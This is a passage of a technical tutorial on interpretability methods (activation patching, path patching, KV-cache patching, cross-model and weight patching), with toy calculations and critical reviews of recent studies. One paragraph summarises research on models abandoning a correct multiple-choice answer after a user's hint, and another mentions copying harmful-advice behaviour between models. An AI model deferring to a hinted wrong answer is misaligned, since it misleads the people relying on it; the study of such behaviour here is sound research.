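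A state restored after layer 5 of GPT-2 XL has 43 frozen MLPs above it, while one restored after layer 40 has only 8. Freezing would therefore tend to reduce the effect of restoring low-layer states more, even if every MLP mattered equally. The position of the transition is better evidence that particular layers matter than the fact that the gap shrinks.

The comparison with attention is also uneven. Because of the causal mask, patching the last subject token leaves the earlier subject tokens corrupted. The patch can change attention at that token only through the token's own query, key and value, so freezing attention there can remove little. Anything attention gathered from clean tokens in layers below the patch is already part of the restored state.

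This may explain the mismatch that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen models, where restoring early attention contributions had a strong effect but freezing them did not. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, freezing the attention layers with the most concentrated effects reduced the effect of restored states by 8%, while freezing the corresponding MLPs reduced it by 84%. In GPT-2 XL, the reductions were 31% for attention and 70% for MLPs. GPT-J shows the same mismatch as the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues suggest that information gets around a blocked attention layer by other paths. But the tests also measure different things, because restoring an attention contribution brings in information from clean tokens, while freezing it removes only the response to the patched token. A small loss from freezing attention therefore doesn't show that attention is unimportant for recall.

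Tests of a route also need a control. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, study why models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In Gemma 2 2B, they tested whether "reader" heads, which attend mostly to the hinted letter, act through later "writer" heads. The writers passed on the readers' effect, but they did the same for three random heads from the same layers, so the route through the writers is not specific to the readers.

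### Path patching

Freezing closes a few routes and leaves the rest open. Path patching does the opposite. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to find out whether one attention head (the sender) directly affects another component (the receiver):

1. Run the source and destination prompts and store the contributions of all heads.
2. Run the destination prompt again, giving the sender its source value and freezing every other head at its destination value. Let MLPs and normalisation respond as usual.
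3. During this run, record the receiver's input, which may be a head's queries, keys or values, or the final state.
4. Run the destination prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver respond.

Step 2 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. No heads are frozen in step 4, so the output shows how the sender's effect on the receiver changes an otherwise normal run.

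In the toy network, the sender is token 1's input and the receivers are the two attention layers. If only the layer-1 attention receives the new input, it adds 1 to token 2 and the layer-2 attention still adds 0. The sum of 2 doesn't exceed the MLP's threshold, so the final state is 2. The final state is also 2 if only the layer-2 attention receives the new input.

| Routes open to the patch | Token 2's final state | Rise |
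|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Layer-1 attention | 2 | 1 |
| Layer-2 attention | 2 | 1 |
| Both, with the layer-2 MLP frozen | 3 | 2 |
| Both, with the layer-2 MLP free | 4 | 3 |

The last unit appears only when both routes are open and the MLP can respond, so there is no single correct way to divide the rise of 3 between the two routes.

### One copy of the input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Wherever one value feeds two components, they give each component its own copy of that value, and they repeat this back to the input until every path has its own copy of the input. A researcher can then change the input along some paths but not others.

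The toy network has four paths from token 1's input to token 2's final state. Each goes through one of the two attention layers, and then either through the layer-2 MLP or around it. For inputs between 0 and 2, where the other MLP contributions are zero, the final state is

$$y = 1 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + \max\big(0,\; 0.5\,x_3 + 0.5\,x_4 - 1\big)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_3$ are the copies that go through the layer-1 attention, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ go through the layer-2 attention. The copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ bypass the MLP. An ordinary patch sets all four to 2 and gives 4. Setting only $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 2 gives 3, the same result as freezing the MLP. Setting only $x_3$ and $x_4$ to 2 gives 2.

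The paths around the MLP therefore account for a rise of 2 and those through it for a rise of 1. These add up to the whole effect because the two groups of paths are combined only by addition. The two attention routes meet before a nonlinear function, so their separate effects don't add up to their combined effect.

In Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, a path-specific effect is the effect of a change that travels only along chosen paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their procedure computes this effect exactly for a network without randomness. The indirect effect through a component is the special case where the chosen paths are all those that pass through it.

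Testing every path separately is not feasible in a real model, because each component that the residual stream can bypass doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, so it has $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) paths at a single token, before counting separate heads or movement between tokens. Researchers instead propose a set of important paths, feed a different text into all the others, and measure how much the output changes.

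Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads in a small two-layer model without MLPs. In the standard account, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then looks for a token marked with the current token and copies it. They scored an explanation 0% if it did no better than feeding a different text into every path through the two induction heads, and 100% if it left the model's loss (its prediction error) unchanged on every example. The paths in the standard account scored only 28.2%. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that process the same tokens raised the score to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the heads also tended to copy earlier words that often recur, whatever came before them, and adding the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The standard account had therefore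 identified real induction heads but missed most of the routes through which they worked.

A high score would still not prove that the list of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set that contains a majority of them would explain the behaviour perfectly, even though the remaining components also contribute to the vote.

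### Mediation and amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A, B and C that ordinary patching can fail to distinguish. In mediation, A affects C only through B. In amplification, A affects C directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens the signal. If B weakens the signal instead, they call it calibration. In both arrangements, patching A or B changes C.

A numerical example shows how to tell them apart. Suppose A is 0 in the destination run and a patch sets it to 1:

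| | Mediation: B = 2A, C = B | Amplification: B = A, C = A + B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A, everything responds | C = 2 | C = 2 |
| Patch A, B frozen | C = 0 | C = 1 |
| Patch only the path from A to B | C = 2 | C = 1 |

Only amplification has a direct path from A to C, and freezing B reveals it. But in a full-sized model, an effect that remains after freezing B could also pass through some other component. Path patching from A to C rules this out by freezing every other component that could carry the effect.

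By this test, the toy network's layer-2 MLP is an amplifier, because the patch still raises the final state by 2 when the MLP is frozen, and the MLP's response adds 1. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, the MLPs look like mediators for states in the lowest layers, because those states lose their effect when the MLPs are frozen.

### Tracing a circuit backwards

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the earlier head in each pair can affect the later head's queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues avoided testing them all by starting at the output and working backwards. For each indirect-object sentence, they took corrupted activations from a version with three unrelated names and measured the change in the logit difference.

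With the final state as the receiver, three heads in layers 9 and 10 that copy the name stood out as direct contributors to the right answer. Wang and colleagues then made the copying heads' queries the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Corrupting the path from these four heads made the copying heads attend more to the repeated name. Finally, they looked for heads that affect these four heads' values and found four more at the second occurrence of the repeated name. Two of them attend to the name's first occurrence, and the other two attend to the token just after it.

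This pattern suggests that the model detects the repetition at the repeated name rather than at the end of the sentence. A sweep over states cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

Which effects count as direct depends on which components the experimenter freezes. Wang and colleagues let MLPs respond, while *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes path patching as restoring all downstream components to their original values. If both attention contributions in the toy network change and the receiver is the final state, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 3. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes no other components. Its scores therefore include effects that travel from sender to receiver through other heads, and the paper states that these scores do not establish direct communication between the two.

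### Following a swap between boxes

Recent studies apply path patching to larger models. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used prompts that describe a rabbit, a sock and a toy in three boxes, then a swap of the contents of two boxes, followed by a question about what one of the boxes contains. For the corrupted prompts, they assigned the objects to the boxes at random. They patched two kinds of route between heads, replacing the receiving head's value input to test what it copies and its query input to test where it attends.

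They worked backwards from the answer in five stages. In each stage, they scored every head as a sender on 100 prompts and kept the 10 to 50 heads whose corruption most reduced the probability of the right object. They then discarded heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy. In Gemma 2 9B, this left 38 of 672 heads. With all other heads set to their average outputs, the model chose the right object in 89% of 300 new examples, compared with 100% for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads reached 34%, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects.

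Path patching had selected the heads in the stage furthest from the answer, but the pruning removed all of them. Oh and Demberg suggest that the residual stream may already carry the information these heads provide, or other heads may supply it. Patching a route can therefore have an effect even when the circuit does not need that route.

Replacing only the attention proportions of a group of heads separated where the heads attend from what they copy. When the proportions came from a prompt that required a different box position, the logit of the object at that position in the original prompt rose by 6.79. When they came from a prompt with different objects in the same positions, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.26. The proportions thus carry the position to look up, not the object's identity.

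Similar routes can use different heads. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced two circuits in CodeLlama-13B, one for objects present from the start and one for objects that a later sentence puts into a box. Each circuit had four groups of heads. The circuits shared some heads in the two groups closest to the answer, but few in the other two. When the researchers exchanged heads between the circuits one group at a time, the group furthest from the answer worked best in the other circuit, even though the two versions of that group had few heads in common.

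### Routes into single neurons

Path patching becomes too expensive when the receivers are all of a model's MLP neurons. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, first rank the possible senders without running any patches. A sender is an earlier neuron or one dimension of an attention layer's output. It adds a varying multiple $c_s$ of a fixed vector $u_s$ to the stream, and the receiving neuron reads the stream along its own fixed direction $w_i$. Their score for the connection is

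$$\text{relevance} = (w_i \cdot u_s)^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(\hat c_s)$$

where $\hat c_s$ is $c_s$ after normalisation. A connection scores high if the two directions align and the sender's activity varies across texts. The variance needs to be measured only once for each sender.

They then tested the ranking by keeping the highest-scoring inputs to a neuron and replacing the rest with their averages. In GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 models, small sets of inputs were enough to keep the neurons' activity close to normal. Moderate restrictions applied in every layer at once, so that errors could accumulate, left the models' ability to predict text largely unchanged. The score covers a neuron's typical behaviour across many texts, so a connection that matters only for a rare task can score low.

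## Following a patched state into later tokens and generated text

When a model writes an answer, each new token adds a column to the grid of states. A patch at layer $l$ can directly affect a new token's states only above layer $l$. But it can also change which tokens the model writes, and those tokens become part of the input for all later ones.

### Stored states and written words

When generating text, software usually keeps a KV cache, which stores the keys and values each layer has computed for earlier tokens, and processes only the newest token. If a patch overwrites token $i$'s state after layer $l$, the token's stored keys and values in layers 1 to $l$ don't change. The model computes those in layers $l+1$ and above from the patched state, and every later token in the answer can draw on them through what is called the state route.

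A patch can affect later text through the generated tokens if it changes the next-token scores enough for the model to choose a different token. The new token enters at layer 0, so it can change every state at its own position and at all later positions. A patch after the last layer can affect later text only in this way, because no later attention uses the patched state.

The toy network from the section on patching one state can show both routes if it writes a third token. Suppose it writes a token with input 2 when token 2's final state is at least 2, and a token with input 0 otherwise. In each layer, attention at the new token adds half of token 2's previous state, and the MLP works as before. In the corrupted run, token 2 ends at 1, so the network writes the token with input 0. Overwriting token 2's layer-1 state with 2 raises its final state to 2, and the network writes the other token.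 Combining each word with each version of token 2's layer-1 state gives four possible final states for token 3:

| Written word | Token 2 unpatched | Token 2 patched |
|---|---|---|
| Original word (input 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| New word (input 2) | 5 | 6 |

When the patched network generates text freely, it ends at 6, which is 5 more than the unpatched network. The new word alone accounts for 4 of that increase. The state route adds 0.5 with the original word but 1 with the new word, because the new word switches on the MLP. The size of the state route's effect therefore depends on the text used to measure it.

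### Telling the routes apart

To close the word route, the researcher feeds the same written answer to the patched and the unpatched model, a procedure called teacher forcing, and compares their states or next-word probabilities at each position. The sweep over models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1 did this with reasoning that the models had already written. Letting both runs write freely gives the combined effect of the two routes. Even then, any difference between the states before the first differing word comes through the state route, because the texts are identical up to that point.

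Reprocessing text written under a patch from the beginning, without the patch, isolates the effect carried by the words. Berg and Kaiser (2026) used this method in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. Their models wrote six short passages about each of two "zones" with meaningless names, then chose between the zones. While a model dealt with one zone, they added to its states a vector that separates descriptions of good moods from descriptions of bad ones. They removed the vector for the other zone and for the choice. The finished text shifted the choice even when reprocessed without the vector, and keeping the keys and values stored during the original run shifted it further. Random directions had much smaller effects.

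In a second experiment, the model wrote all the passages normally, and the researchers added the vector only while the model processed the finished text. The choice shifted again, although the words were the same in every condition. In the table above, the first experiment corresponds to comparing 6 with 5, and the second to comparing 1.5 with 1. The state route had a robust effect in five of the seven models.

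The added vector covered every token of six turns, a far larger intervention than patching one state. The experiments show that the state route can carry an effect, but a single patch may not produce one. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) also intervened repeatedly, adding a fixed vector at the paragraph breaks of a model's reasoning. This shortened its answers on the GSM8K math problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. The model wrote these answers freely, so the figures combine the state and text routes. Much of the shortening may come through the text, if the vector makes the model start its next paragraph with a further step instead of "Wait", but only a comparison with the text held fixed could show this.

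Researchers can also patch the stored keys and values directly. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied them from a fine-tuned model into the original model for the same prompt, and the original model then wrote the answer with its own weights. At the last prompt token, they used the fine-tuned model's keys and values but let the original model choose the first word of the answer, so the fine-tuned model could influence the answer only through the copied keys and values. Habits such as always answering in German mostly carried over, while skills such as extracting records in JSON format did not. For some behaviours, including harmful advice, the result depended heavily on whether they copied the keys and values for the whole prompt or for all of it except the last token.

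Another way to block the state route is to stop later tokens from attending to the patched token. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) does this with masks that leave the stored values and token positions unchanged. Such a mask doesn't remove information that other tokens took from the patched token before the mask was applied. It also hides the token's ordinary information along with the patch, so the patched run has to be compared with an unpatched run that uses the same mask.

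### Setting up the run

The first choice is whether to patch once or at every step. Patching "the last position" edits a different token each time the model writes one, so a single patch has to be tied to a fixed token. Repeated edits can also build on each other, because each new state already reflects the earlier edits. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) avoids this by changing the stored keys and values of one token once, after the model has processed the prompt. Later tokens use the changed keys and values, but the model doesn't process the edited token again. This differs from a state patch because it changes each layer's keys and values separately and may produce a combination that no state would give.

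The next choice is whether to keep the stored keys and values or recompute them. In ordinary runs it makes no difference. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens both ways in six models, always taking the most probable word, and got identical text. In a patched run, recomputing everything from the text without repeating the patch removes the patch's influence through the stored keys and values, leaving only its influence through the generated words. Berg and Kaiser did this deliberately, but a program can also do it by accident. Stored and recomputed values can also differ slightly through rounding, as *Positions Are Not Facts* points out, so small effects need to be compared with an unpatched run that went through the same steps.

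If the model samples its words at random, two unpatched runs can differ as much as a patched run and an unpatched one. The baseline is then how often each outcome that the patch is supposed to cause occurs without it, which takes many unpatched runs to estimate. Loos and Eberle sampled 20 answers per prompt and calculated their margins of error by resampling prompts instead of answers, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

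### Correct and hallucinated continuations of one prompt

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) patched between runs that started from the same prompt but ended differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B generated 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were hallucinated, meaning fluent but false. For example, after "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", some runs continued with "Naypyidaw" and others with "Yangon".

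All runs of a prompt have identical states until the model samples the first word, so they diverge because of the random choice of a word. Akarlar patched a state at this first generated token and let the run continue. The patch therefore brings the effects of one run's word into a text that still contains the other run's word.

With 24 trials per layer, patching a state from a hallucinated run into a correct run caused hallucination in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20. Patching a state from a correct run into a hallucinated run corrected it in at most 33.3% of trials, at layer 24. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% for causing hallucination and 16.0% for correcting it. Resampling the prompt without a patch gave a correct answer in 10.4% of trials. Patching a hallucinated run with a correct state from an unrelated prompt, or with a state from another hallucinated run, gave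 a correct answer in 12.5%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor, a region of states that a run enters easily and leaves with difficulty.

The more successful direction has no unpatched baseline. In Akarlar's counts for the 27 prompts, 55% of ordinary continuations were hallucinated and 32% were correct, so a patch that merely disturbed the run and left the rest to chance would also turn more correct runs into hallucinated ones than the reverse. A suitable baseline would be to continue the correct runs from their first word without a patch and count how many go wrong.

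The individual figures are also unstable. Three of the experiments include the same single patch, at layer 20 on the first written token:

| Experiment | Hallucinated to correct | Correct to hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the layer | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Varying the step | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Varying the number of steps patched | 12.5% | 58.3% |

The two lower figures for turning correct runs into hallucinated ones are close to the 55% seen without any patch. Akarlar reports that patching four steps in a row raises the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, and takes this as a sign that leaving the attractor requires sustained intervention. But a single patch had a correction rate of 29.2% in another experiment, so much of the increase could be due to chance.

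All these trials measure the category of the finished text, so they don't show what the patch did to later states. Akarlar compared the stored states of unpatched correct and hallucinated runs and found that they grow further apart with each step. But those runs contain different words, so the growing distance doesn't show that the state route keeps the runs apart.

### From a chain of thought to a direct answer

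The text a model generates after a patch can also be used to study what the patched state contains. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) inserted states into separate prompts designed to reveal the states' content, such as "Tell me facts about X", and read what the model wrote. They caution that the layers after the patch can add information that the state did not contain.

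This caution applies to *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 GSM8K questions. When told to answer directly, without showing steps, Llama was right on 8.7% and Qwen on 19.8%. With a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer), they reached 84.6% and 89.2%. The researchers copied one state at a time from the chain of thought to the last token of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model write up to 400 tokens.

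At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the questions in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, including most of the questions that the original reasoning got wrong. But each question had many attempts, one for every reasoning token at each of about half the layers. Averaged over early, middle or late layers, 20% to 34% of the patches succeeded.

As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced the states with random vectors of the same length. The answer was still right in only 20.7% of cases, so the content of the state matters. But this still amounts to an average of about 130 successful random vectors per question. To judge the 99.5%, we would need to know how many questions are answered correctly with at least one random vector when equally many are tried.

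Much of the patch's effect seems to come through the text the model then generates. In Llama, patches that made the model write out full reasoning succeeded 62.5% of the time. Patches that produced only a final answer succeeded 10.8% of the time, hardly more than the 8.7% rate without patching. States from verbs often led to full reasoning, while states from numbers mostly led to only an answer, as one would expect if the patch mainly determines how the text begins.

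The last layer provides a cleaner test because the model uses a state patched there only to choose the next token. In Qwen, patching this layer had the highest success rate, at 35.3%. In one Llama example, the model's original reasoning gave a profit of $120,000 on a house. With a state copied in after the last layer, the model began its answer with "increases" and reached the correct figure, $70,000. The patch could have influenced only the choice of that first word, so the model worked out the rest from the question and its own text.

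Mehrafarin and colleagues also found that states from early in the reasoning work best when the model has room for a long answer. With a state from the best single location in the first quarter of the reasoning, the model solved 80% of the questions. They take this as evidence that task-solving information is concentrated there. But Llama solves 84.6% when it reasons step by step without a patch, so a patch that only started the reasoning would score about as well. Giving the unpatched model the patched model's first word would test this. If it solved the questions as often, the patched state would have contributed nothing beyond that word.

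A tight limit on length makes the test harder. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, patching in states from the last quarter of the reasoning worked best, but only after a search over at least 50 locations. These successes are better evidence that a state already held something close to the answer, although such a large search again makes lucky hits more likely.

### A probe at a later tool call

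Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, examined later states directly. Their main model, Qwen3-32B, acted as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop and called software tools to look up users and orders. A call depends on an earlier one if it uses a value the earlier call returned, such as a customer number. A linear probe predicted these dependencies from the states just after the two calls. It ranked a real dependency above a false one 86.9% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a probe given only the order of the calls.

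For the patches, they used 80 pairs of runs that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one dependency. They replaced a state at the earlier call with the corresponding state from the other run and measured how far the probe's output moved towards the other run's dependencies. They first applied the probe to the patched state itself, which moves the output almost by construction. They then ran the model on the existing text with the patch in place and applied the probe at the later call, where they had changed nothing. Because the text was fixed, the patch could affect the later call only through the model's internal states.

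| Patched layer | Shift at the later call | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0038 | −0.0133 to +0.0223 |
| 14 | −0.0033 | −0.0100 to +0.0030 |
| 41 | −0.0113 | −0.0220 to −0.0009 |
| 57 | +0.0082 | +0.0055 to +0.0113 |

The patch at layer 57 moved the probe in the expected direction in 87.5% of the pairs. The effect was tiny, and at layer 41 it had the opposite sign, which Sun and Kazakov attribute to an artefact of that layer. They had decided beforehand to count a clearly positive effect at one middle or late layer as a success. In Llama-3.3-70B, the shifts were larger (+0.0838 at layer 60 and +0.0685 at layer 78), but the shift at layer 20 was again negative. The control at layer 0 gave +0.0799, about as large as the positive results, although its interval included zero.

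The result at layer 57 involves little of the network, because the patch can change only one of the seven layer states that the probe averages at the later call, the one at layer 64. Patches at lower layers could have changed more of the probe's input, but they did not move its output in the expected direction. Layer-skipping experiments on other models also found that late layers have little effect on later tokens. Patching in a state from an unrelated run would be a useful control for testing whether the shift is specific to the dependency or would follow any similar disturbance.

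The patch never changed the agent's next tool call in either model. Sun and Kazakov therefore call the result "representational propagation" and don't claim control over behaviour. Perhaps the calls stayed the same because the earlier tool's output is still in the text, so the agent can find the customer number there whatever the patched state contains.

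## Changing the weights while the input stays fixed

A state patch measures a state's effect under one set of weights, and that effect can be larger or smaller under another. In the toy network, raising the layer-2 attention weight from 0.5 to 1 makes token 2 receive all of token 1's state instead of half. This changes nothing on the destination input, because token 1's state is 0 there. But patching token 1's layer-1 state from 0 to 2 now moves token 2's final state by 3, from 1 to 4, whereas the same patch moved it by 1 with the old weight.

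### Old or new state, old or new weights

Each combination of a state and a set of weights takes one run:

| Token 1's layer-1 state | Old weight (0.5) | New weight (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old (0) | 1 | 1 |
| New (2) | 2 | 4 |

Let $Y(h, W)$ be the output when the state at a chosen location is $h$ and the layers above it have the weights $W$. A prime marks the new version of each. Then

$$\text{state effect} = Y(h', W) - Y(h, W)$$

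$$\text{weight effect} = Y(h, W') - Y(h, W)$$

$$\text{interaction} = Y(h', W') - Y(h', W) - Y(h, W') + Y(h, W)$$

Here the state effect is 1, the weight effect is 0 and the interaction is 2, which add up to the total change of 3. The interaction is how much the state effect grows when the weights change (from 1 to 3), and also how much the weight effect grows when the state changes (from 0 to 2). The four runs give no basis for assigning those 2 units to the state or the weights alone, so a state's influence is a joint property of the state and the components that read it.

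One unit of the interaction comes from attention, which multiplies the state by the weight. Raising the weight by 0.5 and the state by 2 adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ beyond the two separate effects. The other unit comes from the MLP, because the sum exceeds the MLP's threshold only when both changes are made. In a linear network, two patched states would not interact, but a changed weight and a patched state still would, because weights multiply states there too.

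A weight change that has no effect on the output for one input can still have an effect for another. On the source input, where token 1's state is 2, the same weight change raises the output from 4 to 6.

### Swapping the lower or upper layers of two models

Researchers can run the same text through a base model and a further-trained version of it, then copy internal states from one into the other. They call this cross-model patching. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) credits Prakash and colleagues with using it in 2024 to show that training on mathematics had strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

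Patching the trained model's states into the base model at every token of one layer is equivalent to building a hybrid from the trained model's lower layers and the base model's upper layers. Together, those states determine everything the upper layers compute, so copying them has the same effect as copying the weights that produced them. Changes that training made to weights below the chosen layer therefore count as a new state, and changes above it count as new weights. Choosing a different layer moves some of these changes from one category to the other.

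Zhou ran all four combinations, usually with the boundary at about 60% of the model's depth. The base model and its descendant continued the same prompt until their top-ranked next tokens first differed. At that point Zhou measured the logit of the descendant's token minus the logit of the base model's token. All four runs used the descendant's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, so that only the layers differed.

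The table gives the effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's:

| Models | With the base model's states | With the descendant's states | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five base and instruction-tuned pairs | +0.759 | +2.439 | +1.680 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.430 | +3.275 | −0.154 |

In the instruction-tuned models, more than two thirds of the late layers' effect depends on states that the trained early layers produce. The swap made the instruction-tuned model's token the top prediction in 22.3% of cases with the base model's states and in 51.3% with the instruction-tuned model's own states. In contrast, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained on mathematics, work about as well on states from a model without that training. An experiment on the trained model alone would have shown a large late-layer effect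 in both cases, but not whether that effect depended on the trained early layers.

The size of the interaction depends on where one measures it. At randomly chosen later disagreements between the models, it was 56% as large as at the first disagreement. It was positive in all five pairs at every boundary from 40% of the depth upwards, but it fell to +0.340 when only the final layer lay above the boundary. Some decline is unavoidable, because the interaction must be zero when no layers lie above the boundary.

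Released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also trained pairs that differed in only one way. Both models in a pair learned the same answers in the same four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One received the request in ordinary language and the other in an invented code such as "::DAX::". The interaction was larger for the coded version in all six comparisons, by 5.56 logits on average in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. But it varied widely between training runs, and in Llama it was still negative for two of the three coded versions.

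Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers can already interpret an ordinary request, but that trained early layers have to interpret the code before the late layers can act on it. The toy network has an extreme case of this, in which strengthening a connection has no effect until the connection receives a signal.

### States from a trained model under the old weights

Patching the trained model's states into the base model, without changing any weights, gives the state effect alone. The share of the training's effect that this reproduces varies widely.

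*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) did this for a single word in Show-o2, a model that handles both text and images. Given 56 short stories with a question about each, the untrained model answered 41 correctly, and three trained versions answered 47, 46 and 51. The researchers then replaced the untrained model's state for the subject word with a trained version's state at every layer from 0 to 27. With these replacements, the untrained model answered 47, 47 and 49 correctly.

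By this count the states account for most of the improvement, but they account for only 38%, 39% and 21% of the gain in the average margin between the answers. Many of the corrected answers must have had small margins to begin with, so a small change was enough to correct them. The rest of the gain could come from the states of other words, from the trained weights that process them, or from the interaction between the two. Replacing only the state entering layer 27 had almost no effect.

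A larger share of the gain from fine-tuning carried over in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). The base model was right 36.3% of the time. Replacing its layer 18 states with the fine-tuned model's, along the main directions in which the two differed, raised this to 73.0%. Patching 16 directions was enough to reach 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance, although the share of the gap closed is somewhat smaller because the base model did not start at zero. On that task, the base model's own upper layers could use most of what fine-tuning had added below them. The choice of directions mattered, since patching only the coordinates in a plane linked to a Fourier pattern raised accuracy to just 37.3%.

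### When hybrids fall outside both parents

The interaction can also have the opposite sign to the total change. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and scored them with $d'$, which is 0 for guessing and negative when the model's preferences are reversed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, had made these judgements worse on average. Laubrock used model stitching to join the lower layers of one version of a model, from before or after fine-tuning, to the upper layers of the other.

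For summaries of textbook chapters, the 32-layer model Apertus gave these results:

| Lower 8 layers | Upper 24 layers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |

If we treat the output of the lower 8 layers as the state, the state effect is −0.93, the weight effect is +0.16 and the interaction is +0.30, which add up to the total change of −0.47. Combining the fine-tuned lower layers with the base model's upper layers therefore causes about twice the decline that full fine-tuning does. The lower layers have this effect only when combined with upper layers that were not trained alongside them, so we can't say that the early layers explain 198% of the decline.

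Laubrock checked whether stitching disrupts these models in general by having them judge whether statements are true, a task that fine-tuning had affected little. The Apertus hybrids stayed within 0.02 of the range between their parents. But the models were good at that task and close to guessing on the summaries, where small disturbances can reorder the texts. The hybrid with $d' = -0.50$ also put only 39% of its probability on the two permitted answers, compared with 68% in the base model and 83% in the fine-tuned one.

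Cross-model patching then showed which tokens' states carried the change. At layer 16, replacing the states at the summary had little effect in either direction. Replacing the states at the question and answer cue, which come after the summary, transferred the whole difference between the models. The base model's states raised the fine-tuned model from −0.04 to +0.41, and the fine-tuned model's states lowered the base model from +0.43 to −0.42.

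So the weights that carry the change are in the first 8 layers, while the question's states carry it at layer 16. Both can be true because changed weights early in the model can alter what the question's tokens later take from the text. Laubrock notes that early weights can be enough to carry a difference into another network even if the model computes that difference elsewhere. The summary's states also matter, since in Apertus they carried part of the difference up to layer 12, and by layer 16 the question's tokens have already drawn on the summary.

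### Weight Patching

In Weight Patching, Sun and colleagues run the base model on an unchanged prompt, replacing the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time with those from the instruction-tuned model. This tests whether that component's trained weights are enough to supply something the base model lacks.

The result of changing the weights can be compared with a cross-model version of activation patching, which inserts the contribution that the same component makes in the instruction-tuned model on the same prompt. The two methods differ only in whether they change the component's weights or its output.

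The toy network shows how much the results of patching activations and patching weights can differ. Suppose training changes only the layer-1 attention weight, from 0.5 to 1. On the source input, the output rises from 4 to 8, and the layer-2 MLP's contribution rises from 1 to 3 because it receives a larger sum. Inserting that contribution into the old network raises the output to $3 + 3 = 6$, which is half the improvement. Inserting the trained network's MLP weights leaves the output at 4, because training didn't change them. Activation patching therefore attributes part of the improvement to the MLP, even though it began with the layer-1 attention, while weight patching attributes it only to the attention.

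Sun and colleagues measure recovery inside the model instead of in its text. They took pairs of prompts with and without an instruction and averaged the difference between the instruction-tuned model's states. This gave one direction $v$, at the layer where adding it to the base model's states did most to restore the behaviour. If $F(M)$ is the similarity between a model's state at that location and $v$, the score of component $c$ is

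$$E_w(c) = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{F(M_{\text{base with } c \text{ replaced}}) - F(M_{\text{base}})}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}) - F(M_{\text{base}})}$$

This is the recovery formula with the two models in place of the clean and corrupted runs. The activation patching score uses the same formula, but with the component's contribution replaced.

The main experiments tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters on six kinds of instruction, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. Heads in the middle layers and neurons near them scored highest in activation patching, while neurons in the early layers scored highest in weight patching. For the capital-letters instruction, disabling a few of the heads found by activation patching badly damaged performance, but installing only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Installing the early neurons found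 by weight patching recovered much more.

They interpret this to mean that early neurons produce a signal that reflects the instruction, middle-layer heads gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text. To link the first two stages, they traced which earlier neurons supply the top 20 heads found by activation patching, then compared those neurons with the ones found directly by weight patching. Averaged over the six tasks, the overlap was 0.353 in the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.342 in the 8-billion one and 0.365 in the 13-billion one. For the best-matching head it was between 0.54 and 0.57.

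Some of the agreement between the two lists comes from the method, however, because the tracing also scores neurons by how their weights changed in training, combined with a gradient. And with an overlap of about a third, most neurons on either list do not appear on the other.

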